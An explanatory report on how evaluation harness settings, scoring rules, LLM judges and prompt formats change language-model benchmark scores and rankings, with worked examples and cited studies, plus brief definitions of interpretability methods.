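# Do AI benchmark and interpretability results hold when they are measured differently?

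## What is being measured, and what does it mean for a result to reproduce?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a language model can do and to compare models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Interpretability researchers look inside these networks for the parts and signals that produce a given behaviour. Both kinds of research produce claims about a model, usually with a number attached.

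A benchmark score depends on the model, but also on which questions people chose, what text they wrote around them, and what they counted as a right answer. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the benchmark the "what" of an evaluation and the evaluation harness the "how". The harness is the software that loads a benchmark, builds prompts, queries the model, reads its answers and computes a score. One widely used example is the LM Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs* explains that the group built it because minor implementation details often govern a model's score, and papers often leave out the code that others would need to get the same score.

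### From a question in a file to a score

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. An invented example is *Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?*, with the options oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. The benchmark file marks carbon dioxide as correct. Offering fixed options avoids a practical problem with grading free-form answers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that one answer can be worded in many ways, and that the best automatic tools for telling whether two wordings mean the same thing are the very models under test.

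First, an evaluator has to decide which items to include. They can run the whole test set or a sample, and must choose how to handle irregular items. In ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, almost every question has four answer options, but one has five. In HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, three lack the example tests that all the others have.

Next the harness turns the item into a prompt. In the "cloze" format the prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:", and the natural continuation is "carbon dioxide". In the "MMLU-style" format (after MMLU, a large exam covering 57 subjects) the prompt also lists the options beside the letters A to D, and the model has to produce "B". Worked examples, called "shots", may precede the question. The evaluator decides how many to include and where they come from. The setup in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How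 to Evaluate?* (2026) draws them with a fixed random seed, so that every model gets the same ones. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes taking the first five from each subject's development set and presenting them as earlier turns of a conversation.

The scoring method is how the evaluator obtains an answer and marks it. One method uses the model's probabilities instead of having it write an answer. For each option, the harness adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, given the prompt, and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. Suppose the correct answer, "carbon dioxide", is two tokens with a total of −1.6, while "oxygen" is one token with a log-probability of −1.4, and the other two options are far behind. The model is marked wrong. But options with more tokens tend to have lower totals, so many evaluators divide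 each total by the number of tokens. "Carbon dioxide" then scores −0.8 against −1.4 for "oxygen", and the same model is marked right. Biderman and colleagues describe two more variants: dividing by length in bytes, and subtracting the log-probability that the option would have without the question.

The alternative is to let the model write and then search its text for an answer. This requires a rule for picking each next token (decoding) and a method for extracting the answer. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) describes such a setup for GSM8K, a test of 1,319 arithmetic word problems. It uses five worked examples and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The model writes at most 1,024 tokens and stops earlier if it begins a new question. The harness extracts the number that follows four hash signs, so a correct answer without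 them is marked wrong. It removes commas, dollar signs and a final full stop, then requires an exact match.

Whether an answer in the wrong format should count as incorrect depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that evaluators commonly count such answers as incorrect, but advises testing models in ways that keep formatting from being the bottleneck. The LFM2 developers wrote their own harness because the parsers in open-source ones may miss correct answers. For MMLU, it takes the model's most probable token or, if that is not a valid letter, the most probable of A, B, C and D. Someone whose program needs a bare letter from the model might reasonably prefer to count any other format as incorrect. Token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, so evaluators have to let those models write out an answer.

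The last choice is how to average scores across subjects. If a model gets 90 of 100 history items right and 150 of 300 law items, it scores 60% when every item counts equally and 70% when every subject does. The official MMLU script counts items equally. Biderman and colleagues say that this choice changes scores by several percentage points and that papers often do not report which method they used.

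One complete set of such choices is a configuration. In the cloze format alone, four ways of comparing options, zero or five worked examples, and two ways of averaging make 16 configurations, even if the wording of the prompt stays the same. There may be no single right configuration. *Best Practice* (2026), from the government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to mark all models' outputs by the same criteria but allows some flexibility in the prompt. Using the same prompt for every model suits some questions, but if the aim is to learn what each model can do, a prompt that works badly for one model reveals little about what that model can do.

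### Harness and scaffold

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as opening files, running code or searching the web, until a task is finished. The model itself only produces text, so software called a scaffold gives it tools, memory and a control loop. In a coding test, when the model outputs a request to open a file, the scaffold passes it on and returns the contents. The evaluation harness supplies the task and grades the finished code.

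Many people use "harness" for both the evaluation software and the scaffold that turns a model into an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines both an "evaluation harness" and an "agent harness (or scaffold)", and says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) says that many of the terms have no universally accepted definition. It uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the agent. A reported gain from "a better harness" could therefore come from a change to the test or to the system being tested. Below, "harness" means the evaluation software, and "scaffold" means everything that turns a model into an agent.

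### Repeatable, reproducible, robust

A result is *repeatable* if the same team gets it again with the same code and settings. It is *reproducible* if other people get it with the same model and the same nominal method, meaning the method as described in the publication. For example, "MMLU with five worked examples" is a nominal method, but it leaves most of the choices above open. A result is *robust* if the conclusion still holds under a different but equally defensible configuration. Any score will collapse if the prompt is bad enough, so anyone who claims that a result is not robust has to argue that the second configuration was as reasonable as the first.

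Other sources define these terms differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), in *Artifact Review and Badging*, uses "reproducibility" only when an independent group obtains the result with the original authors' code and data, and "replicability" when the group builds its own. ACM swapped the two definitions in 2020, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains, so older computing papers may use the words the other way round.

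A result can be repeatable without being robust. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model that EleutherAI released in 2022, on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC. It scored 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% in the MMLU-style format, about what guessing among four options would give. Both formats are scored from the model's probabilities, with no random draw, so the same team running the same code should get either number again. But the first score suggests that the model knows a fair amount of school science, and the second suggests that it knows none. After looking at the model's outputs on similar tests, the developers attributed the low scores to a failure to follow the lettered format. They added that, had this format been standard at the time, they might well have decided that their training data was garbage and wasted a lot of staff and computing time on the wrong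 problem. GPT-NeoX-20B is old and was not trained to follow instructions, so we can't infer from this result how large the gap would be for current models.

### What an interpretability result looks like

Benchmarks measure a model's outputs without looking inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field work with activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. Three kinds of interpretability result recur in the chapters below, each with its own configuration.

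A *circuit* is a small part of a network's computation that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. It often consists of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the well-known induction circuit, one head records which token came before which, and a second head uses this to predict "Petrov" when a text that has mentioned "Ana Petrov" reaches "Ana" again. Researchers can report a circuit as just a list of positions, such as layer 3, head 1 and layer 4, head 2. They typically find these by disabling components, measuring how much the behaviour suffers, and keeping the ones that matter. This requires choosing a set of prompts, a measure of the behaviour, a replacement for the disabled component (zeros, an average, or its value on another prompt) and a cut-off for which components matter. To say that a second model has the same circuit,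 researchers must also choose what counts as the same. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, as Trott (2025) observes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, so matching lists would be the wrong test. Trott proposes that circuits might correspond in what their parts do, how deep in the network they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other parts, or which region of the network's weights or activations they occupy. Two circuits can match in one of these respects and differ in the rest.

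A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to approximate a model's activations using a few active features out of many. It approximates a list of activations x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, where b is a constant, the d's are directions learned in training and then fixed, and each f measures how strongly a feature is present. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, with all but a few dozen at zero for any one token. A common form of training penalises both the approximation error and the total size of the f's (the sparsity penalty). The result is a dictionary of features, which researchers give labels such as "legal language" after reading the texts that activate each one most. Researchers choose the layer, the number of features, the weight of the sparsity penalty, the training text, the random starting point and how to decide whether a label fits.

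A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One simple way to make a vector for politeness is to record the activations on polite replies and on matched replies that are not polite, then subtract the second average from the first. The researcher adds a multiple of this difference at some layer while the model writes. The claim is that this makes the replies more polite. The researcher chooses the example texts, the layer, the multiple and the measure of politeness, and also whether to check for other effects on the model.

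### How precise is a score?

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 items correctly, which is 70%. Had the authors of the benchmark written 200 other questions of the same kind, the score would have come out a little different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a large unseen population of possible questions. The typical distance between the observed score and the accuracy on that whole population is the standard error. For items marked right or wrong it is

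√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n the number of items. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3/200) = 0.032, or about 3.2 percentage points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, here from 63.6% to 76.4%. If researchers drew many new sets of 200 items and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole population of items.

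This rests on two assumptions. The first is that the evaluator cares about the population the items were drawn from. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the US standards agency's work on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The interval for the fixed benchmark is narrower because it excludes the random variation from choosing items. The second assumption is that the items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may miss several questions. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

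Most people want to compare two models rather than score one. Say model A gets 70% and model B 76%. If each took its own set of 200 items, the two errors combine, as the square root of the sum of their squares, to 4.4 points. The interval for the difference then runs from −2.7 to +14.7 points, and A may well be the better model. Now let both take the same 200 items, with these invented results:

| | B right | B wrong |
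|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 134 | 6 |
| **A wrong** | 18 | 42 |

The scores are still 70% and 76%, but the evaluator can now calculate the difference on each item, which is zero for the 176 items where the models agree. The standard error of the average difference falls to 2.4 points, and the interval becomes +1.3 to +10.7, which excludes zero. This paired comparison is more precise because a hard set of questions lowers both models' scores, so much of the luck in the choice of items cancels out. The variance of A − B is the variance of A plus the variance of B minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is positive when the models tend to find the same items hard. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares this to a medical trial that measures the same patients before and after treatment.

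McNemar's test addresses the same question using only the 24 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) uses this test to compare ways of asking multiple-choice questions, counting the items that each method "fixed" and "broke" relative to a baseline.

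The gain from pairing is often smaller than in the table, where the two models agree unusually often. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates it for typical models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems. Their scores must differ by 11 points to be significant at the 5% level when compared separately, and by 8 points in a paired comparison. Pairing requires no extra runs, but it needs each model's result on every item, which a leaderboard with one number per model doesn't provide. Of the 57 harnesses that Zhao and colleagues examined, 96.5% compute averages, but only 22.8% offer any measure of uncertainty, such as error bars.

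This kind of error bar also accounts only for the choice of items. Biderman and colleagues reported GPT-NeoX-20B's 72.4% with a 95% margin of 1.8 points, which by the formula above corresponds to roughly 2,400 questions. Changing the prompt format moved the score by 46 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that variation from the choice of prompt, judge or temperature (the setting that controls randomness in decoding) does not shrink as the number of items grows. A bigger benchmark would therefore have narrowed the margin on each of GPT-NeoX-20B's two scores but not the gap between them. The error bar also doesn't correct for the winner's curse, the upward bias in a score when a researcher picks whatever scored best.

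## Why do two harnesses give one model different scores on the same questions?

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, the top model on it at the time, had a much lower MMLU score there than in its developers' own paper. The company Hugging Face produced the leaderboard with EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness. LLaMA's developers had adapted code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, and HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, contained a third version. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* lists the scores of eight models under all three, here in per cent:

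| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The LM Evaluation Harness scored LLaMA-65B 15 points lower than the original code did and Falcon-7B almost 10 points higher, so adding the same number to every score would not have corrected the harness's results. The ranking also changed, with Falcon-40B overtaking LLaMA-65B for first place and Falcon-7B rising from last place to just above LLaMA-7B. Hugging Face describes a hypothetical team that builds a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B, gets 48.8% where the published figure is about 64%, and concludes that it made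 a mistake in training.

All three implementations gave the model five worked examples before each question. Their prompts differed slightly. For instance, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness put "Question:" before the question, and the LM Evaluation Harness left out the opening line that names the subject. They differed more in how they determined the model's answer. The original code chose the letter from A to D that the model gave the highest probability. HELM had the model write its answer, so the right letter had to be more probable than every other token, not just the other three letters. The LM Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the text of each option.

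With identical prompts, a model could never score lower under the original code than under HELM, because a letter that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. Yet Falcon-7B scored 2.4 points lower under the original code. Something besides how the probabilities were compared must have differed, perhaps the wording of the prompts, but its effect was small compared with the gaps in the last column.

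Contributors to the LM Evaluation Harness later rewrote its MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. The package therefore computes MMLU scores differently depending on the version.

### One question, four ways to score it

The invented question from the previous chapter was about the gas that plants take in to make sugar, with the options A, oxygen; B, carbon dioxide; C, nitrogen; and D, helium. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the token "Carbon", 0.25 to "B", 0.20 to "A", 0.05 to "C" and 0.04 to "D", and spreads the rest over other tokens.

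The score of a complete answer is again the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each given the tokens before it. This example treats each letter and its period as one token, with the letter's probability. After "B.", the model might give "carbon" a probability of 0.60, since it could also write "CO2", and then give "dioxide" 0.95. After "A.", it might give "oxygen" 0.90. "B. carbon dioxide" would then have a probability of 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.14, and "A. oxygen" would have 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. The nitrogen and helium answers would have much lower probabilities.

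| What the harness compares | Carbon dioxide | Oxygen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the four letters | 0.25 | 0.20 | Right |
| The most probable of all tokens | 0.25 | 0.20 | Wrong: "Carbon" has 0.30 |
| Log-probabilities of the full answers | −1.95 | −1.71 | Wrong |
| The same, divided by the number of tokens | −0.65 | −0.86 | Right |

In the second row, the model loses the point even though it was probably about to write the correct answer. In the third, the correct answer loses to the shorter one, and dividing each answer's score by its number of tokens reverses the result again. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) describes this length-normalised scoring as the default in common evaluation code. But the correction can go too far and favour an option just because it has a long, predictable ending. "Dioxide" is almost certain once the model has produced "carbon", so it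 raises the average but is little evidence that the model knows any biology.

Hugging Face considered adopting the implementation with the highest average score, to bring out as much of the models' ability as possible, and thought this favoured the original code. But in the figures above, HELM averages 42.6% and the original code 42.3%, so the rule hardly separates them. Hugging Face also thought that comparing only the four letters may help weak models too much, because it rules out every other reply.

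A harness that compares the probabilities of the answer options always gets an answer, because one of them will rank highest. A model that has to write its answer may instead refuse, ramble or run out of space. Some studies have to use both methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics, ranked options by log-probability for open models and had closed models write their answers. Any gap between open and closed models on that test may therefore come partly from the scoring method.

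Written answers and option probabilities can both work well for scoring the same model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers without worked examples, 75.2% when it wrote them after five examples, and 75.8% when Verma compared the log-probabilities of the options after a plain prompt. The fourth way also used probabilities, but put the question in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Verma then read the probabilities of the letters at the very start of the reply, where this model did not reliably put its answer, and the score was 21.1%, below what guessing would give.

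Verma's first three configurations seem equally defensible, and their scores differ by two points. The fourth is better called a mistake, but a reader couldn't tell that from its score of 21.1% alone. A similar comparison, between scoring answer probabilities with a chat template and scoring written answers, gave a gap of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Verma did not establish why the models differ so much. An evaluator who tested only Mistral-7B would have had little reason to expect a large gap on the other models.

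### The same settings in three packages

Two harnesses can give one model different scores even when their nominal settings match. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, HELM, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect with the same nominal settings: greedy decoding, no worked examples, 300 questions and the same random seed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the model scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, a span of 21.7 points. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a span of 22.7 points. The version of lm-evaluation-harness used did not include BBQ. HELM's score was lower than Inspect's on TruthfulQA but higher on BBQ, so neither package consistently gives higher scores.

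Li and colleagues warn against attributing these gaps to any single choice, because the packages do not score the same thing. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the log-probabilities of the benchmark's own answer texts. HELM joins the question and answers and ranks the results. Inspect lists the answers beside letters, compares the probabilities of the letters, and looks up separately which letter is correct. The packages also put different text around the question and use different chat templates. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require editing the test definitions inside all three packages.

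Each package also drew its own sample of 300 questions, and the samples may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap between 46.0% and 67.7%. If the draws were random, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, and the gap is more than five times that.

A more controlled comparison shows that the scoring method could be responsible. In their own harness, Li and colleagues kept the model, questions and prompt fixed, and switched between reading a written answer and comparing probabilities. This changed the TruthfulQA score of Qwen2.5-7B, compressed to 4-bit precision, by up to 46.8 points. In the wider experiment, the order of models also reversed on every benchmark. The choice of method can therefore produce a gap of more than 21.7 points, but this doesn't prove that it caused the gap between the packages.

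Using a larger model does not reliably reduce the variation in scores. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B using two prompts with both scoring methods. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, the range of scores shrank from 34.6 points for the smaller model to 6.8 for the larger one. On TruthfulQA, it grew from 49.4 to 63.1. In a second model family, Yi-1.5, the range also shrank with size on XSTest and grew on TruthfulQA.

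Some differences between harnesses are bugs. After auditing their code, Li and colleagues fixed several errors and recomputed all 612 scores in their experiment. Individual scores changed by as much as 51 points. Most of the largest changes came from prompts with five worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The old code cut off the ends of long prompts and searched only the beginning of the reply for an answer. Someone using the old version would have reported the same settings as someone using the new one.

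### Finding the answer in the text

*A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for models that take images and sound, scores on benchmarks with the same name also differ between evaluation engines. When its separate answer verifier scored the same predictions, the results varied far less. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from how the engines scored the models' answers.

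Verma isolated this step by having Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 arithmetic problems of GSM8K once, then marking the saved replies with three rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.4%. Accepting only the number after four hash signs gave 87.9%, because some correct answers were elsewhere in the reply. A looser rule looked for phrases such as "answer is", or for an equals sign near the end, before falling back on the last number. It gave only 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from an intermediate step of the calculation.

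Harnesses also limit how many tokens a model may write, and a model that reaches the limit may be cut off before it gives its answer. In a separate experiment, Verma varied only this limit. With 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% and hit the limit on 59% of the problems. With 512 tokens it scored 92.0%, and with 1,024 it scored 93.2% and almost never hit the limit. When Verma turned on reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before answering, the model used all 256 tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Limits that suit a one-letter answer are too low for models that reason first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that the open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

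Harnesses differ in how they handle a reply in which they find no answer. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines the code of eight published benchmarks for models that take both images and text. Three pick the option whose spelling is closest to the reply, however different the two are. Two choose an option at random, one assumes "yes", and one marks the reply wrong. The last uses a language model to extract the answer first, then picks the option with the closest spelling if that fails.

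The closest-spelling rule can give a model credit for a reply that doesn't answer the question. MMAD, a benchmark for industrial inspection, includes yes-or-no questions about whether a part is defective. One model replied, "The object is a nail." The rule matched this to "Yes", which happened to be correct, so the model got the point.

Hasan and Lwowski applied different scoring rules to the same saved replies to 1,670 MMAD questions. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under the closest-spelling rule and 44.4% when unreadable replies counted as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2%. Three other models always gave a clean letter, and their scores did not change. Both gaps stayed above 17 points with a limit of 64 tokens instead of 16, so most of the unreadable replies were not cut-off answers.

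Neither rule was accurate. Hasan and Lwowski had people review 110 of the unreadable replies without seeing the correct answers. The models had committed to an option in only 23% of them, but the closest-spelling rule marked 72% as correct. Another 17% stated the correct answer in words, such as "No.", which a harness that accepts only letters would mark wrong. Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting how often models fail to give a readable answer, along with scores under at least two rules. This seems sensible, since the share of unreadable replies limits how much their treatment can affect a score.

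It does not limit every kind of extraction error. In the same study, the harness found a letter in every reply from a reasoning model, but the score changed by 9.5 points depending on whether the harness kept the first letter or the last. A model that reasons in writing may name several options before it gives its final answer. Of the thirteen scripts released with MMAD, eleven keep the last letter and two keep the first.

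The differences may be much smaller for a current model and a simple test. Epoch AI compared how four libraries run GPQA-Diamond. EleutherAI's library prompts the model to think step by step and, for models reached through an API, sets the temperature to 0 by default. OpenAI's simple-evals requires a last line of the form "Answer: B" and uses a temperature of 0.5, as does Groq's openbench. The code OpenAI released with gpt-oss uses a temperature of 1.0 and prompts only for the letter of the final answer. The average score of gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% when Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature.

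Epoch AI does not count this as evidence that the settings matter. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, and repeated runs with one implementation varied about as much. It adds that developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores match independent runs, and that prompts typically have little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks. The choice of company hosting an open model can matter more. Hasan and Lwowski's three unaffected models are consistent with this. Reasonable harnesses are less likely to give a model different scores when it reliably finishes its answers and gives them in the expected form. A harness can still mis-score such a model by reading the wrong position or stopping it too early.

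### When another language model does the marking

When an answer is not just a letter or a number, such as an essay or a piece of medical advice, evaluators often use a second language model as a judge. The judge may choose the better of two answers or mark one answer against a list of criteria. The judge model, its version and its instructions then become part of the configuration. Unlike a fixed rule for finding letters, a judge can also give the same text different marks on different runs.

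LLM judges differ greatly in how strict they are. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average marks of the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with human graders, between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant offset doesn't affect correlation, so a study that reports only correlation will miss the largest difference between the judges. Moving to a newer version of a judge shifted the marks by up to 133 points. Averaging several marks from one judge makes the result steadier but doesn't remove the offset. Sunkavalli found that calibrating a judge with 30 to 100 human-marked essays was enough to remove most of the error that calibration can correct.

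Changing the judge can lower some models' scores more than others, which alters the gaps between them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini and GLM-5.3-Flash as judges of the same saved answers to 3,931 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The answers came from seven models that the researchers had trained to answer health questions, using other language models to reward good answers. The same model came first under both judges, and all seven scored lower under GLM-5.3-Flash. But the model trained with rewards from GPT-4o lost 5.1 points and the one trained with rewards from GPT-4o-mini lost 3.1, while the other five lost between 0.7 and 2.5. Perhaps models that learn from a GPT judge pick up habits that another GPT judge also rewards. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two models.

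The judge's instructions also matter. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, studied Arena-Hard, in which a judge decides which of two answers is better. Running the judge again with the same instructions changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of the prompts, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so the total score moved by only about one point. Yorke then asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. The total fell by 4.09 points, and the share of changed outcomes was 28.2 percentage points higher than between identical runs. Telling the judge to put accuracy first barely moved the total, but the share of changed outcomes was 6.7 percentage points higher than between identical runs. That difference matters to someone who uses the individual verdicts, for example to select training data, even if someone who only wants the total could ignore it.

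*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports the most heavily documented test of a judge's consistency. Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a model can tell from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem if the final answer will be right. They first preregistered thresholds for how consistent the judge had to be. The judge missed the thresholds, so they never got to the original question. They logged 52,988 requests during the audit, but stress that this is not the sample size. The two main results rest on 31 groups of repeated rankings and 100 repeated requests.

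For the repeated rankings, the judge read part of each of four solutions and estimated the probability that each would end in the right answer. Zhu and Zhang ranked the four by probability, repeated this in the same session, and measured the agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They required a median of 0.90 and got 0.40, although the median change in the probabilities was only 0.007. The correlation was low because the solutions were almost tied. In about 84% of the problems, all four were right or all four were wrong, and the smallest gap between neighbours in a ranking was typically less than a billionth. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their choice of problems caused the near-ties. We can therefore learn little from the 0.40 about how consistently a judge ranks answers that clearly differ in quality.

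For the other result, a judge ranked ten solutions at once, and Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests again the next day. The full ranking came back unchanged 78 times, short of the required 99, and later tests found as much disagreement within a single day. But the judge put the same solution first 95 times, and 98.6% of all pairs stayed in the same order. If Zhu and Zhang had been free to choose their measure after seeing the results, they could have called the same judge unreliable or almost perfectly stable. The right measure depends on how the judge will be used. A benchmark that needs only the better of two answers can tolerate changes that would ruin a study of complete rankings.

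An earlier version of Zhu and Zhang's test had a more basic problem. The judge had to reply A or B, where one letter meant that the solution would turn out correct. When they swapped the letters' meanings, the ranking of the solutions tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63. The near-ties probably made this worse, but random noise alone would give a correlation near zero. They then asked each question both ways and averaged the results, which cancels a simple preference for one letter.

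Zhu and Zhang also tested whether the judge could recognise errors. They made 3,060 comparisons between one correct solution and nine that each contained a deliberate slip. The judge ranked the correct solution higher in 79% of cases when the slip put the final answer off by between 0.1% and 1%, and in 98.6% when it was off by between 10% and 100%. The judge was responding mainly to the kind of mistake, since bigger errors were not easier to catch within four of the five types of slip. For off-by-one slips that put the answer off by 100% or more, it preferred the correct solution in only a third of 36 comparisons. A model that tends to make off-by-one mistakes could get a better mark from this judge than a model that makes just as many mistakes of other kinds.

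## Do rankings survive a change of prompt or scoring method?

A ranking stays the same if a new configuration raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount, but early research on prompts found that scores do not move together. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the formatting of prompts and moved scores by tens of points, enough to change which model came out ahead. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found large differences in scores between paraphrased instructions. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) moved models by several places on a public leaderboard by changing details of its setup.

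Rankings can change because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), models had the same best prompt template on only about 30% of datasets.

### Twenty-six ways to run the same test

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (V.S. Raghu Parupudi, August 2026) examines how the configuration affects individual items. Twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice items under each of 26 configurations. The items included 1,000 each from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of commonsense sentence completion), and 679 from TruthfulQA.

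In 24 of these configurations, the model wrote its answer. These 24 combined four prompt templates with six orders of the options. Three templates labelled the options with letters and one used digits. The other two configurations did not list the options in the prompt. They used likelihood scoring, which picks the option whose text has the highest probability under the model, given the question.

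Parupudi calls an item *robust* for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. Any other item is *fragile*, even one the model gets right under 25 of the 26.

The reference configuration used plain letters, the original order of options and written answers. Gemma-4-31B came first with 88.0%, but its score ranged from 30.6% to 88.6% across all configurations. Even the narrowest range, for Mixtral-8x7B, was 18.5 points. Of the questions a model answered correctly under the reference configuration, it got an average of 85% wrong under at least one other. The typical configuration reversed the reference order of about 29% of the 66 pairs of models, and four models came first under at least one configuration.

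Parupudi then compared each pair of adjacent models in the reference ranking on the items that were robust for both. Five of the 11 pairs had identical results on those items, and four more differed on only one. Fragile items accounted for 95.7% of the average gap between adjacent models. Parupudi concludes that the items models answer stably do not determine the order of adjacent models.

### How much of this comes from a few bad configurations?

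The four winners are far from equal:

| Configurations | Winner | Winner's score | Lead over second place, in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letters (6) | Gemma-4-31B in all | 87.3–88.6% | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses (6) | Gemma-4-31B in all | 81.5–82.5% | 187–240 |
| Letters with a longer instruction (6) | Gemma-4-31B in 4, Qwen3-14B in 2 | 74.2–75.4% | 7–27 |
| Digits (6) | Qwen3-14B in all | 60.1–62.8% | 91–292 |
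| Likelihood scoring (2) | Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, one each | 60.5–61.0% | 1 and 3 |

Between them, two models rank first in 24 of the 26 configurations. Two others rank first once each, with leads of one item and three items out of 3,679, which are effectively ties. Mixtral also loses first place if TruthfulQA is left out. The grid is better described as having two winners, plus a tie for first under likelihood scoring. Mixtral's part in that tie is still striking, because it ranked eleventh of 12 under the reference configuration.

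The order of the options hardly affects which model ranks first, but the template does. Replacing letters with digits moves first place from Gemma-4-31B to Qwen3-14B in all six orders, by at least 91 items, which is too large a margin to attribute to chance. But the digit template seems to be a poor way to measure these models. No model scored above 63% with it, though Qwen3-14B scored 80% under the reference configuration. Parupudi allowed eight tokens for each reply and marked unreadable replies as wrong, so Qwen3-14B may have ranked first with digits because it was better at replying with a bare digit, not because it knew more. The released data include counts of unreadable replies, but Parupudi left separating them from wrong answers to future work.

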